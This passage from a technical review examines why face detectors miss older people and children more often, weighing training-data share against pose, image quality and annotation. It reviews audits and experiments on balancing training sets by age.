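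Rolf and colleagues show that, under the full formula with equal constants for both groups, minimizing overall error always requires giving the minority a larger share of the training set than it has of the population. Each group's best training share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). If p is 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the population should make up about 12% of the training set.

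The simplified formula exaggerates how much a group's own faces help. It predicts an infinite error for a group with no faces in the training data, but Moussi and colleagues' detectors did well on people they had never been trained on. Rolf and colleagues apply their own formula only above a minimum number of examples per group.

Variety is a third quantity, and neither formula includes it. The videos of four-month-olds in *Infant AFAR* contain 116,000 labelled frames but show only 43 infants, all recorded in the same experiment. Onal Ertugrul and colleagues trained a network on videos of 13-month-olds, filmed with different cameras and lighting, and tested it on the four-month-olds. Its agreement with human coders on raised cheeks was 0.34, compared with 0.59 for the network trained on adults. On lowered brows and smiles, the network trained on 13-month-olds did better.

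If a developer includes each of 400 older faces four times, the group's weight in the loss rises almost as much as if there were 1,600 different faces, but the detector still learns from only 400.

### Which part of a gap more data can reduce

A gap may have several causes at once, and only some of them respond to new photographs. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts:

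error = noise + bias + variance

The gap between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. This sum applies to the false negative rate, which for a detector is 1 minus recall, but Chen and colleagues tested it on predictions of income, hospital deaths and book ratings, not on faces.

**Variance** is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. If two detectors trained on different samples of 400 older faces miss different people, variance is high. Training on more faces from that age group reduces it.

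**Bias** here means the error that remains, compared with the best possible predictor, after averaging over random training samples. It arises when the model isn't flexible enough to suit both groups, as with the single number stuck at 0.05c. Chen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model. Changing the mix of ages can also help because it shifts the model's compromise between the groups, but adding more data in the same proportions can't.

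Yang and colleagues found that the heavy RetinaFace had almost the same spread in recall between age groups as the light one, 1.51 points compared with 1.54. The heavy version has many more parameters, so it should have narrowed the age gap much more if a lack of flexibility were the main cause. This is one piece of evidence that it isn't.

**Noise** is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information it has. A face eight pixels high and half hidden by a hat may be indistinguishable from the background. If one age group appears in more such pictures, no amount of training data will equalise recall. Chen and colleagues prove that a model can then close the gap only by using extra information, such as a sharper photograph, or by performing worse than it could on the easier group.

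To find out which part dominates, a researcher can train the detector on growing subsets of the data and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues expect each curve to follow αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and the constants differ by group. If the curve for older faces is still falling steeply, more of them should help. If it has levelled off well above the curve for other adults, the difference is in bias or noise, and collecting more faces of the same kind would be wasted effort. The floor, δ, is hard to estimate because αn^(−β) tends to make up most of the error with realistic amounts of data.

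### Other reasons a detector may miss some ages

People also photograph age groups in different ways, and each difference can produce a detection gap that looks as if it were caused by a group's share of the training data.

- **Pose.** At an IoU threshold of 0.6, Mittal and colleagues found that MTCNN detected 66% of frontal faces and 36% of profiles. For RetinaFace the figures were 82% and 76%. A baby lying in a cot or on a parent's shoulder is often side-on or upside down.
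- **Face size.** In the same tests, BlazeFace missed small faces and RetinaFace had trouble with large ones. Children in class photographs have small faces, and babies in family snapshots often fill the frame.
- **Blur and lighting.** Small children move, and people photograph them indoors. Mittal and colleagues report that dimly lit faces were harder to detect than bright ones.
- **Colour.** MTCNN and BlazeFace failed on greyscale images. If a test set includes old photographs, age groups may differ in how many of their pictures are black and white.
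- **Occlusion.** Glasses, hats, dummies and blankets cover different parts of the face at different ages. Yang and colleagues point out that glasses, which are associated with age, can also help a detector.
- **Box-drawing habits.** An annotator who takes the top of the box up to the hairline will draw taller boxes for babies and bald men. If the detector stops at the forehead, the IoU will be lower for these faces.

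These differences can also favour a group with a small share of the training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that their detector did best on people aged 18 and under because many pictures of them are clear, centred portraits.

Mittal and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion about training data than their evidence supports. They note that most faces in WIDER FACE have typical poses and normal lighting, and that detectors trained on it do best on such faces. From this they "safely deduce" that a skew in training data carries over into performance. But a profile shows one eye and half a mouth, so it would probably be harder to detect even if half of the training faces were profiles. Likewise, if a detector misses more faces from an age group that is rare in the training data, that doesn't show that the rarity causes the misses.

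### An experiment to separate the causes

Isolating the effect of training share requires changing the ages in the training set and nothing else. Moussi and colleagues' study comes closest to doing this for a face detector. They kept the number of training images equal and gave every group in the test set the same mix of difficulty. But they only removed groups completely and didn't test intermediate shares.

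A version for age could train the same detector on four sets of photographs:

| Training set | Older faces | Different older people | Other faces | Older share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Swapped | 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |
| Enlarged | 2,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 5% |
| Repetitive | 2,500 | 500 | 7,500 | 25% |

When an older face replaces another, the two should match in size, blur, pose, lighting and occlusion. Otherwise the swap would also change how many small or blurred faces the detector learns from. Annotators should draw all the boxes by one written rule. The researcher should train each version of the detector several times from different random starts, and set its threshold so that all versions produce the same number of false boxes.

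All the detectors would then run on two test sets, one of photographs in their natural mix and one of older and younger faces matched on the same conditions as the training faces. If the baseline detector has an age gap on the natural photographs but not on the matched ones, the gap comes from the conditions rather than the ages in the training set.

If a gap remains on the matched faces and the swapped set narrows it by raising recall for older people, adding older faces helps. The enlarged set has as many older faces as the swapped set, but keeps them at the original 5% share. If it does just as well for older people, the number of older faces matters, not their share. If it does worse, the extra younger faces have outweighed the older ones in the loss, and giving older faces more weight might work as well as finding new ones. If the repetitive set does worse than the swapped set, the detector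 needs pictures of more older people, not just more pictures of the same ones.

A fuller experiment would test several shares between 0% and 20%. In Rolf and colleagues' two image tasks, overall error rose sharply when one group's share fell below 10% or 20%, but changed little in the middle of the range. An experiment that compared only 25% with 50% could easily find no effect, even if raising the share from 1% to 5% made a large difference.

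## Which age groups detectors miss most

In almost every audit, general-purpose face detectors do worst on older people, but the size of the gap varies. Results for children also vary. One detector did best on people aged 18 and under, while several others were less stable on children than on middle-aged adults. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in the audits' photographs and definitions of error.

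### RetinaFace on WIDER FACE

The audit by Yang and colleagues is the most useful for studying the effect of training data, because the training and test faces both come from WIDER FACE and many have age labels. They tested two versions of RetinaFace, following its developers' code and training procedure. The light version extracts image features with a small network, MobileNet, and the heavy version uses a larger one, ResNet-50.

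| Measure | Light RetinaFace | Heavy RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Group-average recall by age | 65.19% | 70.87% |
| Spread between age groups | 1.54 points | 1.51 points |
| Spread between men and women | 1.55 points | 1.08 points |
| Spread between skin tones | 1.31 points | 0.96 points |

The larger network reduced the gender spread by about 30% and the skin tone spread by about 27%. But the age spread barely changed, so it was clearly the largest of the three in that network.

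With a spread of 1.54 points, the best and worst served age groups are at least 3.1 points apart, and at most 4.4 if there are four groups. Part of that gap is sampling error. If the 12,000 labelled validation faces were divided equally among four groups, Lum and colleagues' proposed correction would reduce the spread to between 1.3 and 1.4 points. The correction would be larger if one group were very small. The age gap is therefore modest on this test, even though WIDER FACE contains many difficult photographs.

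Yang and colleagues also plot recall for each group, using the light version. Skin-tone groups with fewer training faces had lower recall. Age groups followed the same pattern, except that people aged 18 and under had the highest recall despite having a smaller share of the training faces than other groups.

Yang and colleagues attribute children's advantage to clean, centred portraits, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have used WIDER FACE's boxes and pose labels to compare children's and adults' faces of the same size and pose. Their explanation would be right if the advantage disappeared in that comparison; otherwise, something else would have to explain it.

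The labelling may also have made results for the youngest group look better. If the small faces at the back of school photographs got no age label, mostly portraits would remain in the test. The group is broad enough that good results on teenagers could hide many missed toddlers.

### A small test with hand-drawn boxes

Mittal and colleagues built a dataset called Fair Face Localization with Attributes (F2LA) from photographs on the web. They drew the bounding boxes by hand and labelled more than ten attributes of each face, including an age class (child, young, middle or old). They ran four pretrained detectors (MTCNN, BlazeFace, DSFD and RetinaFace) on 288 test faces. MTCNN did poorly on old faces and on male faces. Mittal and colleagues emphasise disparities by gender and skin tone, not age.

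With so few faces, only a very large age gap would be convincing. If the four age classes were equal in size and the detector had a true recall of 0.80 for all of them, the best and worst measured recalls would still differ by about 10 points on average, by chance. The loosely drawn boxes that lowered the measured accuracy for men could also explain part of MTCNN's poor result on old faces, if most of those faces are male.

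The test measures detectors as their developers released them, and these differ in design as well as training. Mittal and colleagues also fine-tuned detectors on F2LA, which tests a remedy.

### Older faces in noisy images

The largest audit, by Dooley and colleagues, started with 66,662 photographs from four datasets. They altered each photograph in 15 ways, such as blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity, which brought the total to 5,066,312 images, including the originals. They ran all of them through commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and through the academic detectors MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

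The four datasets differ in ways that affect the results. Adience and UTKFace contain pictures cropped around one face, while MIAP has whole scenes, often with several people. The Casual Conversations Dataset consists of videos of actors who gave their own ages, and Dooley and colleagues took one frame from each video. To limit the imbalance, they used no more than 1,500 images from any combination of traits, such as women aged 25 to 35. Even so, Adience supplied only 895 images of people aged 60 or over, compared with 3,000 of people aged 25 to 35.

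The oldest group was the least stable in every dataset. An earlier paper by the same team, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, reported one exception, Google's service on MIAP. For the later paper, the team scored all six detectors by average precision and found no exceptions.

The earlier paper also reports the size of the difference for the academic detectors as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means that a detector was more stable on middle-aged people than on the oldest group.

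| Dataset | Groups compared | MogFace | TinaFace | YOLO5Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 25–35 and 60+ | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| MIAP | Middle and older | 2.85 | 1.10 | 3.34 |
| UTKFace | 19–45 and 65+ | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

Suppose a detector's output stays the same for 80% of noisy images of middle-aged people, which is odds of 4 to 1. The figure for the oldest group would be 78% with an odds ratio of 1.10 and 55% with an odds ratio of 3.34. Few users would notice a gap of 2 percentage points, but a gap of 25 points could make a product unreliable for older people.

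Dooley and colleagues suggest that the ratios may be largest on MIAP because its images show natural scenes with several faces. The mix of men and women may also contribute a little, since men appear in 76% of the MIAP images of older people but only 42% of those of middle-aged people, and the academic detectors were less stable on men. But the odds ratios between women and men on MIAP were 1.07 to 1.15, far too small to explain an age ratio of about 3.

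Age differences in the errors of commercial services were often small. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) added noise to images and counted an error whenever the number of faces a service found changed. The likelihood of an error rose by 2.3% per decade of age on Casual Conversations and by 2.7% on UTKFace. Across a fifty-year age gap, the first figure adds up to about 12%, or roughly ten errors per hundred images instead of nine. On MIAP, though, Amazon's service made 145% more errors on the oldest people.

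### Stability is not recall

Each detector is compared with its own output on the clean image, so it can look stable on a group whose faces it often misses. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 younger faces in clean photographs and 81 after noise is added, while for older faces it finds 60 of 100 and then 57. It still finds 95% of the older faces it first detected but only 85% of the younger ones, so it looks more stable on older people even though it misses far more of them.

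In the 2021 study, Dooley and colleagues checked their face counts against boxes that they drew by hand on 772 images. Errors in the counts had a correlation of 0.91 with precision measured from the boxes, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They reported that the services' error was far below 1% on clean images and at least 7% on noisy ones. With so few errors on clean images, any age gap across them as a whole is likely to be small, although the services could still do much worse than average on a small group. Low error is also expected when pictures are already cropped around a face.

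In bright videos, the odds of an error were 15% higher for people aged 45 to 64 than for those aged 19 to 45, but in dim videos they were only 8% higher. This is puzzling, because poor light should widen the gap if older faces tend to get lower confidence scores. The choice of reference might explain the result. The services may have already missed the hardest older faces in the original dim images, which would exclude those faces from the comparison.

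Dooley and colleagues state that they did not study causes or the detectors' training. Their results are strong evidence that noise affects detection of older faces more, but they don't show that a lack of older faces in the training data is the cause.

### Ages that people reported themselves

Sony AI's *FHIBE*, a benchmark released in 2025, avoids some of these problems. Annotators drew a box around each face, and the people photographed reported their own ages. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people, all of whom agreed to take part and were above the age of majority in their country.

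FHIBE therefore has no children, and it has fewer older adults than its makers wanted. The project paid participants and aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the people who sent in photographs were still disproportionately young.

Sony AI tested RetinaFace and models for other tasks, including recognising people and estimating body poses. The models tended to do better on younger adults, but the results varied by model and task. This is consistent with the direction of the other audits' findings, but it summarises several tasks and doesn't measure the age gap in face detection separately. Because the finding concerns adults, it neither confirms nor contradicts RetinaFace's good results on people aged 18 and under.

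FHIBE's photographs are also easier than many in WIDER FACE. Each shows one or two people, and the rules required a camera of at least eight megapixels and excluded most blurry images. A detector could have almost no age gap on these photographs and a large one on photos of crowded streets. But a gap that appears in FHIBE can't be due to crowds or tiny, blurred faces.

### Wrinkles on a simulated face

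In real photographs, it is hard to separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of how they were photographed. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) avoids this problem by using a computer-generated head in a virtual room. The researchers varied its skin from smooth to heavily wrinkled, and also changed its skin tone, its angle, and how far its eyes and mouth were open. They then sent the pictures to face detection services from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++.

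The faces the services missed tended to be more wrinkled than those they found, although skin tone made a bigger difference. Every picture showed the same room, so family portraits and crowded events can't explain the difference in wrinkles. This suggests that looking older can itself make a face harder to detect.

But the test changed only the texture of the skin. Real ageing also changes the shape of the face, and people may wear glasses or have less hair. The difference was also hard to see in 1,000 randomly generated faces, but became apparent when the researchers used an algorithm that learned from earlier failures where to look for more. Such a search is good at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show how common they are, and it may have exaggerated the pattern by returning to the same kinds of faces.

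IBM's service had the least extreme skew. The researchers attribute this to improvements IBM made after an earlier audit, and conclude that attention to training data can greatly reduce bias. The result is consistent with their conclusion but doesn't establish it, because they had no detailed description of any service's training data and did not compare IBM's service before and after the improvements.

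### Children outside portraits

Results for children were less favourable in the tests with added noise than in the WIDER FACE audit. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* reports that detection was less stable for the youngest group than for middle-aged people in six of nine combinations of detector and dataset. On Adience, MogFace and TinaFace did worse on both the young and the old than on the middle age groups. YOLO5Face mostly became less stable as age increased.

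The cropped images may explain part of the contrast with WIDER FACE. If children normally benefit from being at the centre of a portrait, they should lose that advantage when everyone's picture is cropped the same way. But MogFace and YOLO5Face were also less stable on young people in MIAP, where the pictures show whole scenes. Either children don't benefit from portraits in MIAP, or noise affects their faces enough to outweigh the benefit.

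*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, which look for whole bodies in street scenes that nobody has framed around a child. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and every detector had a significant gap. This is not evidence about faces, because children differ less from adults in head size than in body size. But it is a good reason not to assume that results from portraits apply to street cameras.

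*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a field trial of a system that finds children on video and estimates their ages. Its recall was 48%, counting only children whose faces were detectable. The trial did not measure recall for all the children present. If the system could detect the faces of only half of them, for example, that recall would be 24%.

Infants are another gap. Bin-Obaid and colleagues point out that developers built the general face detectors with photographs of adults, adolescents and young children, so good results on people under 18 are weak evidence of how well they detect newborns in hospital.

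### How well training share explains the results

The poor results for older people fit the idea that detectors do worse on groups that make up a small share of the training data. Older adults are scarce in the face datasets that record age, and detectors do worst on them in most of the audits. Recall by age on WIDER FACE also followed training share, except in the youngest group. But several other causes could also produce the poor results for older people, such as wrinkles that make faces harder to detect and differences in how people photograph them.

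The youngest group on WIDER FACE is the clearest exception, with high recall despite its small share of the training faces. Other differences can therefore outweigh a small share, though adding more children might still raise recall further. The number of training faces alone is not a reliable guide to which group a detector misses most.

The academic detectors provide a second reason for doubt. MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face all competed on the WIDER FACE benchmark, and their developers describe training them on its photographs. Yet their odds ratios on MIAP range from 1.10 to 3.34. If the training photographs were the same, differences in age shares can't explain this range, so network design or training details must matter. However, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* raises the possibility that the released version of MogFace was also trained on Adience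 and UTKFace.

The ranking of the detectors also changes with the test photographs. YOLO5Face had the largest age difference of the three on MIAP and the smallest on Adience and UTKFace. Audits of gender are also inconsistent. According to Moussi and colleagues, one study found that face detectors do better on women and another found the opposite. An age gap therefore depends on both the detector and the photographs, so a developer can't assume that a gap measured on cropped portraits will be the same in photographs of crowds.

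Training share may also fail to explain the errors on older men. On the Casual Conversations dataset, the 2021 study by Dooley and colleagues found that the odds of an error were 4% higher for men than for women at ages 19 to 45, and 14% higher at 65 and over. But in two large face recognition datasets, people aged 50 to 69 made up a larger share of the men's images than of the women's. If the commercial services were trained on similar data, we would expect more errors on older women. Nobody outside the companies knows what data they used, so this is only weak evidence against training share as the explanation.

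Evidence from expression recognition, a different task, also suggests that some age gaps persist when the training data change. *Faces or Models?* (2026) tested five models, and all of them were less accurate on middle-aged faces than on young ones, and least accurate on older faces. The accuracy gap between young and older faces was 13.6 to 15.2 points for the three models trained on the RAF-DB dataset and 11.7 to 13.7 points for the two trained on AffectNet.

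The dataset made a much bigger difference to the reliability of the models' confidence scores. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose with age for all three RAF-DB models, in one case from 0.20 to 0.33. For the AffectNet models, it stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every age. A face detector with unreliable scores for older people could miss them at a threshold that works well for everyone else.

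But errors in expression recognition don't translate directly to detection, because a face detector can misclassify an expression and still draw the box in the right place. The models recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age, while the two AffectNet models' recall on neutral faces fell from over 90% for young adults to about 30% for older ones. Perhaps wrinkles led them to classify neutral faces as emotional.

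Even where age gaps follow training share, the evidence is thin because there are few age groups to compare. With three adult groups, recall would fall in the same order as training share one time in six by chance. None of these audits changed only the ages in a training set, so they can't show how much of older people's disadvantage would disappear if the detector had been trained on more older faces.

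## Balancing the training set by age

Balancing means changing which faces a detector learns from, or how often those faces appear in training, without changing the loss function. Suppose a developer has 4,000 photographs containing 10,000 faces: 1,500 of people under 18, 8,000 of people aged 18–59 and 500 of people aged 60 or over. The table shows five ways to make the groups equal.

| Method | Under 18 | 18–59 | 60 and over | Different real faces aged 60 and over |
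|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1,500 | 8,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Drop faces from the larger groups | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Repeat faces from the smaller groups | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 500 |
| Draw equal numbers for each batch | a third | a third | a third | 500 |
| Collect new faces | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Generate synthetic faces | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 500 |

Dropping faces is quick and reduces the compute needed for training, but here it discards 85% of the data, including two thirds of the children. The discarded adults also include many of the faces in profile, under hats or in dark rooms that help a detector learn to find faces of any age. Recall for older people could therefore fall even though their share rises from 5% to 33%. A milder version keeps all the children and older people but only 3,000 of the adults, which doubles the older group's share to 10%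 and discards half of the data.

Repeating faces keeps every face in the training set, but each older face now appears 16 times in every pass through the data, and a pass takes 2.4 times as long. The main risk is overfitting. The network may memorise those 500 faces and their backgrounds, and learn little about older faces in general. Developers often flip, crop or recolour the copies, which varies the pictures but adds no new people.

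Equal batches carry the same risk. A network updates its parameters after each small batch of examples. If each batch has 30 faces drawn at random, about one in five contains no older face. Drawing ten faces from each age group instead ensures that every update includes older faces, and the developer can change the mix during training without making copies. But the detector still sees each older face 16 times for every time it sees each adult face.

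Collecting new photographs is the only way to add new people to the training set. Matching the number of adult faces would take 6,500 more children's faces and 7,500 more older faces. That is 14,000 new faces, more than the original dataset contains. Yang and colleagues describe collecting real images as effective but expensive, and especially difficult for under-represented groups. New photographs also tend to come from different sources than the original ones. If the extra older faces were all studio portraits, the detector might improve very little on older people in crowds.

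It can also be hard to tell whether adding new faces helped. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* combined images from several datasets into one with a more even mix of ages, races and genders. A gender classifier trained on it correctly classified 63.2% of women aged 60–69, compared with 57.9% for a classifier trained on FairFace and 68.0% for one trained on UTKFace. The study apparently tested each classifier on images from the same dataset it was trained on, so these differences may only reflect how difficult the test images were.

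### Synthetic faces

An image generator can produce thousands of older faces, but its output depends on its own training data. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used a generator trained on the FFHQ dataset and notes that the generated faces inherit that dataset's mix of people. A generator trained on few faces of people over 80 will probably produce few such faces, and may draw them badly.

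Results from face recognition, a related task, are not encouraging. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) names the gap between synthetic and real images as a main obstacle to training on synthetic faces alone. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) describes a demographically balanced synthetic dataset, GANDiffFace, that looked more realistic than some others but produced a less accurate recogniser. How realistic a face looks to people is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for training. *SynthFaces* (2026), a newer balanced dataset, reports a mean accuracy of only 76.4% on five recognition benchmarks, which it attributes to an early stage of training.

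*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that software for spotting AI-generated faces can overfit to one generator's quirks, so fairness gains may not carry over to real footage.

Face detection avoids one of these difficulties, because a detector can learn from a single picture of each invented person, while a recogniser needs many varied pictures of the same one. But a detector needs whole scenes, and generators often produce portraits. If a developer pastes synthetic older faces into real photographs, the detector may learn to find the pasted edges instead of the faces. It would then do well on a test with more pasted faces but detect real older people no better than before. None of these studies trained a face detector on synthetic older faces, so it is unknown how much such faces would help.

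### Photographs with several ages

The example has so far treated faces as separate items, but a face detector trains on whole photographs. If the developer repeats a photograph to add an older face, this also repeats every other face in it. Suppose the 500 older faces appear in 400 photographs, which also contain 1,200 younger adults and 200 children.

| Times each photograph with an older face appears | Under 18 | 18–59 | 60 and over |
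|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 77.3% | 8.4% |
| 16 | 11.7% | 67.5% | 20.8% |

If the developer could repeat faces separately, including each older face 16 times would produce as many older faces as adult ones. Repeating whole photographs 16 times raises older people's share only to 21% and lowers the children's share. More repeats can't raise the older share above 26%, the proportion of older people in the 400 photographs that include them. Discarding all 3,600 photographs without an older person would also raise the share only to 26%.

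The developer can't solve this by deleting the other guests' boxes, because training would then treat their faces as background. Cropping the picture around the grandmother removes the guests, but it also makes her face large and central, and so easier to find. The developer can also leave the guests' faces out of the loss, which is a form of reweighting.

Developers of general object detectors have the same problem when common and rare objects share a photograph. *Class Imbalance in Object Detection* (2024) describes a widely used method called repeat factor sampling. If group c appears in a fraction f_c of the photographs, its repeat factor is

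r_c = max(1, √(t / f_c)),

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. Each photograph then gets the highest factor of any group in it, or the mean of their factors. In the example, older people appear in 10% of the photographs, so their factor is 2 if t is 0.4. If children appear in 25% of the photographs and adults in more than 40%, their factors are 1.26 and 1. A photograph with all three groups gets 2 under the first rule and 1.42 under the second. The square root keeps the number of repeats moderate, but the outcome depends heavily on t, which needs careful tuning.

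This formula counts photographs and ignores how many faces each one contains. *Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection* (2023) replaces f_c with the geometric mean of the group's share of photographs and its share of boxes. For older people, these shares are 10% and 5%, so the mean is 7.1% and the factor rises from 2 to 2.4. *Exponentially Weighted Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection Model Training* (2025), a paper on drone surveillance, also criticises counting photographs alone.

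Researchers designed these methods for rare kinds of object, each with its own label. Older faces have the same label as all other faces, so the benefit for them may be smaller. The formulas also require the ages of the people in each photograph, and people have judged the ages of only a minority of the faces in WIDER FACE. A classifier could label the rest, but *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that the FairFace classifier's accuracy on age averaged 73% across three datasets and was lower on the two that include children. A sampler based on its labels would therefore repeat many photographs of people outside the intended age groups.

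### A direct test on a face detector

Recent work on fairer training for face detectors has mostly dealt with traits other than age. *GPU Accelerated Bias Mitigation in Face Detection Using Variational Auto Encoders*, a master's thesis, presents a detector trained on celebrity photographs and addresses race, gender, glasses and lighting. Moussi and colleagues studied ethnicity and sex.

The only direct test of balancing by age comes from Mittal and colleagues. They took MTCNN, pretrained on WIDER FACE, and fine-tuned it on the full F2LA training set (1,000 photographs with 1,486 faces) and on subsets balanced by gender, skin tone or age. They tested each version on the same 288 faces used to test the pretrained detectors. Fine-tuning changed only the last layer of the second of MTCNN's three networks, so the detector could combine its existing features differently but couldn't learn new ones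 for older faces.

With the age-balanced subset, the spread in recall between age classes fell from 6.13 to 3.16 points at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Mittal and colleagues don't specify which version of the detector had the 6.13-point spread, but it was almost certainly the pretrained one, because they describe a fall in the skin-tone spread from 8.44 to 5.60 in the same way and elsewhere give 8.44 as the pretrained detector's figure. The drop in the age spread therefore combines the effect of balancing with whatever effect fine-tuning on F2LA would have had without it.

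Comparing the balanced subset with the full training set would separate the two effects. The table gives the spreads that Mittal and colleagues report numerically.

| Spread in recall (points) | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on full set | Fine-tuned on balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, IoU 0.5 | – | 5.10 | – |
| Age, IoU 0.6 | – | 3.72 | – |
| Age, IoU 0.7 | 6.13 | – | 3.16 |
| Skin tone, IoU 0.6 | 8.44 | 6.54 | 5.60 |
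| Gender, IoU 0.6 | 7.36 | 8.68 | 8.38 |

For skin tone, fine-tuning on the full set produced about two thirds of the reduction, and balancing added the remaining 0.94 points. For gender, fine-tuning widened the spread, and balancing reversed only 0.30 points of the increase. Women's recall was 94.87% with either training set, while men's was 77.51% with the full set and 78.11% with the balanced one. These percentages imply that the test had 169 men, so the detector found only one more man after balancing by gender. Although the balanced subset was smaller than the full set, training on it did no measurable harm.

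There is no full-set figure for the age spread at a threshold of 0.7. The full-set spread fell from 5.10 at 0.5 to 3.72 at 0.6, so it could have reached about 3 at 0.7 without any balancing. This is a guess, though, because the gender spread rose from 5.85 to 8.68 between the same two thresholds.

The test is also too small to measure such differences well. If the four age classes were the same size and each had a true recall of 0.80, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 3.8 points, more than the 3.16 left after balancing. If the true recall were 0.50, the average spread would be about 4.7 points, not far below the original 6.13.

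Another possible explanation is that MTCNN was partly learning to draw boxes the way F2LA's annotators do. Fine-tuning on the full set raised the average of men's and women's recall at an IoU of 0.6 from 63.6% to 86.2%, and such a large gain from adjusting one layer suggests that the boxes changed in this way. Better-fitting boxes could narrow the age spread at a strict threshold like 0.7 even if the detector found no additional faces. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that balancing the training set by age narrows the gap. It is also weak evidence that balancing doesn't help, because full training on a large balanced dataset could change far more than one layer.

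### Older faces in recognition software

In face recognition, *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (Albiero, Bowyer and colleagues, 2019) tested three recognisers on mug shots of people aged 16 to 70. An age classifier put 12–15% of the recognisers' training images in the oldest group, 53–56% in the middle group and 29–35% in the youngest. Two of the recognisers did worst on older people, as their small share of the training images would suggest, but generally did best on the young, even though the middle group had many more training images. The third, ArcFace, was almost equally accurate at every age despite its unbalanced training data.

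Albiero and colleagues then fine-tuned ArcFace separately on young, middle-aged and older faces, with the same number of people and images in each set, and also on all three sets combined. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that each version matched when its threshold was set to wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

| Faces used to fine-tune ArcFace | Ages 16–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–70 |
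|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.89 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Young | 98.39 | 98.47 | 95.08 |
| Middle-aged | 98.19 | 98.33 | 95.77 |
| Older | 99.37 | 99.37 | 99.27 |
| Equal numbers of each | 98.27 | 98.56 | 97.16 |

Fine-tuning on older faces gave better results for every age group than the other fine-tuning sets, but worse results than no fine-tuning. It also beat the equal mix, which contained the same older faces plus as many from each of the other groups. This is hard to explain by age alone. One possible explanation is that the images of older celebrities were cleaner or more varied. With another recogniser, however, fine-tuning on older faces gave 80.75% for older people, compared with 85.64% after fine-tuning on middle-aged faces and 90.51% without fine-tuning.

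Albiero and colleagues also trained recognisers from scratch on equal numbers from each age group. They conclude from both sets of results that imbalance in the training data doesn't cause the lower accuracy on older people. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that equal numbers don't reliably remove the gap. They didn't train a recogniser from scratch on an unbalanced set of the same size, so they can't show whether balancing narrowed the gap.

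A face detector might also respond differently to balancing because it only has to separate faces from background. The recognisers' main problem with older people was that they gave pairs of different older people similarity scores that were too high, and a detector doesn't have to tell people apart. More varied examples of older faces could therefore help detection even if they don't help recognition.

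Removing faces from the training set also had mixed effects in face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes experiments that removed about half of the men's images from a large dataset to match the number of women's. With a standard loss, accuracy on white men's mug shots rose from 91.6% to 95.0%. With a newer loss that performs better overall, it fell slightly, from 99.81% to 99.65%. The effect of removing data therefore depends on the training method, so a result for one detector may not hold for another.

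### Repeating and dropping faces in age estimation

Panić (2025), in *The Impact of Demographic Composition in UTKFace and APPA-REAL Datasets on Fairness*, argues for moderately reducing the largest group instead of repeating images from the smaller groups until they match it in size. The evidence comes from age estimation, and the groups are ethnic rather than age groups. Panić reanalyses experiments from *Ethnic Representation Matters* (2024), which trained a network on more than 30 mixtures of faces from each of two datasets.

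One of them, APPA-REAL, has 6,686 white, 674 Asian and 231 Black faces. The table shows the network's average error in years.

| Training mixture | White | Black | Asian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.42 | 6.45 | 6.86 | 0.20 |
| Smaller groups repeated until equal | 6.45 | 6.97 | 6.57 | 0.22 |
| Equal, then 20% of white faces dropped | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.07 | 0.04 |

To make the groups equal in size, the researchers had to repeat each Black face about 29 times, and the error for Black people rose by half a year. They rotated, shifted, zoomed and flipped the images at random, but this evidently didn't make up for the lack of different people. Asian faces needed only about ten repeats each, and the error for Asian people fell. Repeating faces may therefore help up to a point and then do harm, although one experiment can't establish where that point is.

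The network was less accurate for all three groups when trained on the mixture with the smallest spread than when trained on the original data. This is called levelling down, where the gap narrows because the groups that were doing better lose accuracy and no group gains any. The same thing happened with UTKFace, where dropping 90% of the Asian faces gave the smallest spread. Asian people had the lowest error to begin with, and it rose from 3.67 years to about 5.

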